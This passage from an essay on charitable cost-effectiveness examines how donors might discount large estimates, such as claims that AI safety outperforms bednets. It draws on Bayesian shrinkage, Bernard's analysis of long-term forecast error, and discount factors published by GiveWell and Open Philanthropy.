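The arithmetic is right, and the reply works if the estimate is too high by one known factor that doesn't depend on the size of the claim. For example, if a model counts every researcher as a hundred, correcting it divides every result by 100, and a 1,000-fold lead becomes tenfold. But any lead smaller than a hundredfold would disappear. The recent estimate of $150 per life makes AI safety 33 times as cost-effective as nets, and a hundredfold cut would make it a third as cost-effective.

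The reply fails if larger claims tend to be wrong by larger factors. Suppose the typical error, on the logarithmic scale, is half the size of the claim, and the prior has a spread of 0.7:

| Claim | Typical error | Median after shrinkage | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times nets | Factor of 3 | 4.6 times | 2-fold |
| 1,000 times nets | Factor of 32 | 3.4 times | 290-fold |
| 1,000,000 times nets | Factor of 1,000 | 2.0 times | 490,000-fold |

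A bigger claim now earns no more money. The means don't grow steadily either: they are about 7, 10 and 7.

Whether errors grow like this depends on how the estimator reached the large number. If only one number in her calculation is a guess, typically wrong by a factor of about 3, the result is typically wrong by the same factor. If she multiplied nine independent guesses of that quality, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 30, because errors on a logarithmic scale grow with the square root of the number of guesses. Claims about AI safety are often large because they multiply guesses about how money affects research, how research affects risk, and how lower risk affects the distant future. But a claim can also be large because of a well-established number, such as how many people are alive. The donor should therefore examine the guesses in the calculation rather than penalize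 a claim for its size alone.

A cut of any size also assumes that the grant does some good. If this kind of research has no effect on the risk, the revision factor is zero, which eliminates any lead, however large.

### Benefits in the far future

Estimates that count future generations have another source of error, because effects are harder to predict the further in the future they are. David Bernard tried to measure how quickly this difficulty grows in *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* (Rethink Priorities, 2023).

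He used eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash grants, psychotherapy and the Kenyan deworming trial. For each trial, he forecast the later results from the earlier ones as if he didn't know them. He used other data to estimate how early outcomes relate to later ones, then applied that relationship to the treated and untreated groups. He forecast the same result from different starting dates so that he could compare short and long forecasts without the comparison being distorted by some questions being easier than others.

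The forecasts were too pessimistic by 0.047 standard deviations on average, and he corrected for this before measuring the noise. The noise, measured as squared error, grew slowly, by about 0.0009 a year (95% confidence interval −0.0013 to 0.0031), so the data are compatible with no growth.

Bernard then assumed that the growth continues forever and that the prior expects no effect, with a variance of 0.054. The weight on a forecast t years ahead is:

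weight = 0.054 ÷ (0.054 + 0.0009 × t)

A forecast 60 years ahead gets half weight. Using unrounded figures, Rethink Priorities reports that the weight falls to 10% after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168. The introduction to its report gives 1,600 and 18,000 years, which don't match the inputs. Under other assumptions about how the noise grows, the weight reaches 10% after between 68 and 13,276 years.

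Bernard's preferred figures would reduce a claim that counts the same benefit every year for a million years to about 600 years' worth, a cut of roughly 1,700-fold. His least favourable case with steady growth would reduce it to about 110 years' worth.

These numbers extrapolate far beyond the 20 years of data. They also depend on Bernard's choice to keep the prior's variance the same for every year. He acknowledged that if the variance grew as fast as the noise, distant forecasts would lose no weight. One reader thought it should shrink instead, because an action today probably matters less in ten million years than in ten. Distant forecasts would then deserve an even larger discount. Work on extinction also differs from the programmes in the trials because it aims to move humanity into a safer state that lasts, while the benefits of a cash grant may fade. Bernard thought his model could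 still represent this as a stream of benefits, but he had no data on how well anyone predicts such a stream.

### Discounts that funders have published

The clearest published figure comes from Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both GiveWell's recommendations and more speculative work in global health and wellbeing, such as research and policy advocacy. To compare the two, it had staff from both organisations estimate the cost-effectiveness of samples of each other's grants.

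GiveWell and Coefficient Giving nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, where Coefficient Giving's estimates were 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's. On Coefficient Giving's own grants, its estimates were 1.27 times as high as GiveWell's in 2022 and roughly 3 times as high in 2025, when different researchers looked at a different set of grants. Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both sides and raised the "fudge factor" it uses to convert between its units and GiveWell's from 1.18 to 1.6.

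GiveWell puts less trust in such comparisons, because estimates for speculative work depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to estimate. The factor of 3 also measures disagreement between two teams, and both could be wrong in the same direction. Dividing the 1,000-times claim by 3 would give about 333, but none of the grants compared was for AI safety.

Funders also put discounts inside their estimates. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes a grant for work on a cheap way to detect lead in paint. Staff gave the method a 50% chance of becoming an accepted standard and assigned its development only 10% of the credit for the benefits. The estimate was about 6,500 in the funder's units, against a bar of about 2,000, and it stayed above the bar when staff made any single input pessimistic. But halving both the credit and the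 share of countries that adopt the method would reduce it to about 1,600, below the bar, and both halved values are within the range staff thought plausible.

For groups that raise money for other charities, Open Philanthropy uses something closer to a fixed factor. It looks for at least $2 raised per dollar spent, and says the size of this margin is subjective.

In another case, a trial of a cholesterol drug for tuberculosis, staff revised their assumptions more than a year after making the grant. They lowered the chance of success from 40% to 30% and expected the drug to reach patients ten years later than they had first assumed. But they also thought the grant would speed up its arrival by three years instead of one. Allowing for fewer tuberculosis cases by then, the changes together raise the estimate by a factor of about 1.8. A standard discount for speculative grants would have moved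 this estimate in the wrong direction, judging by what staff knew before the trials finished.
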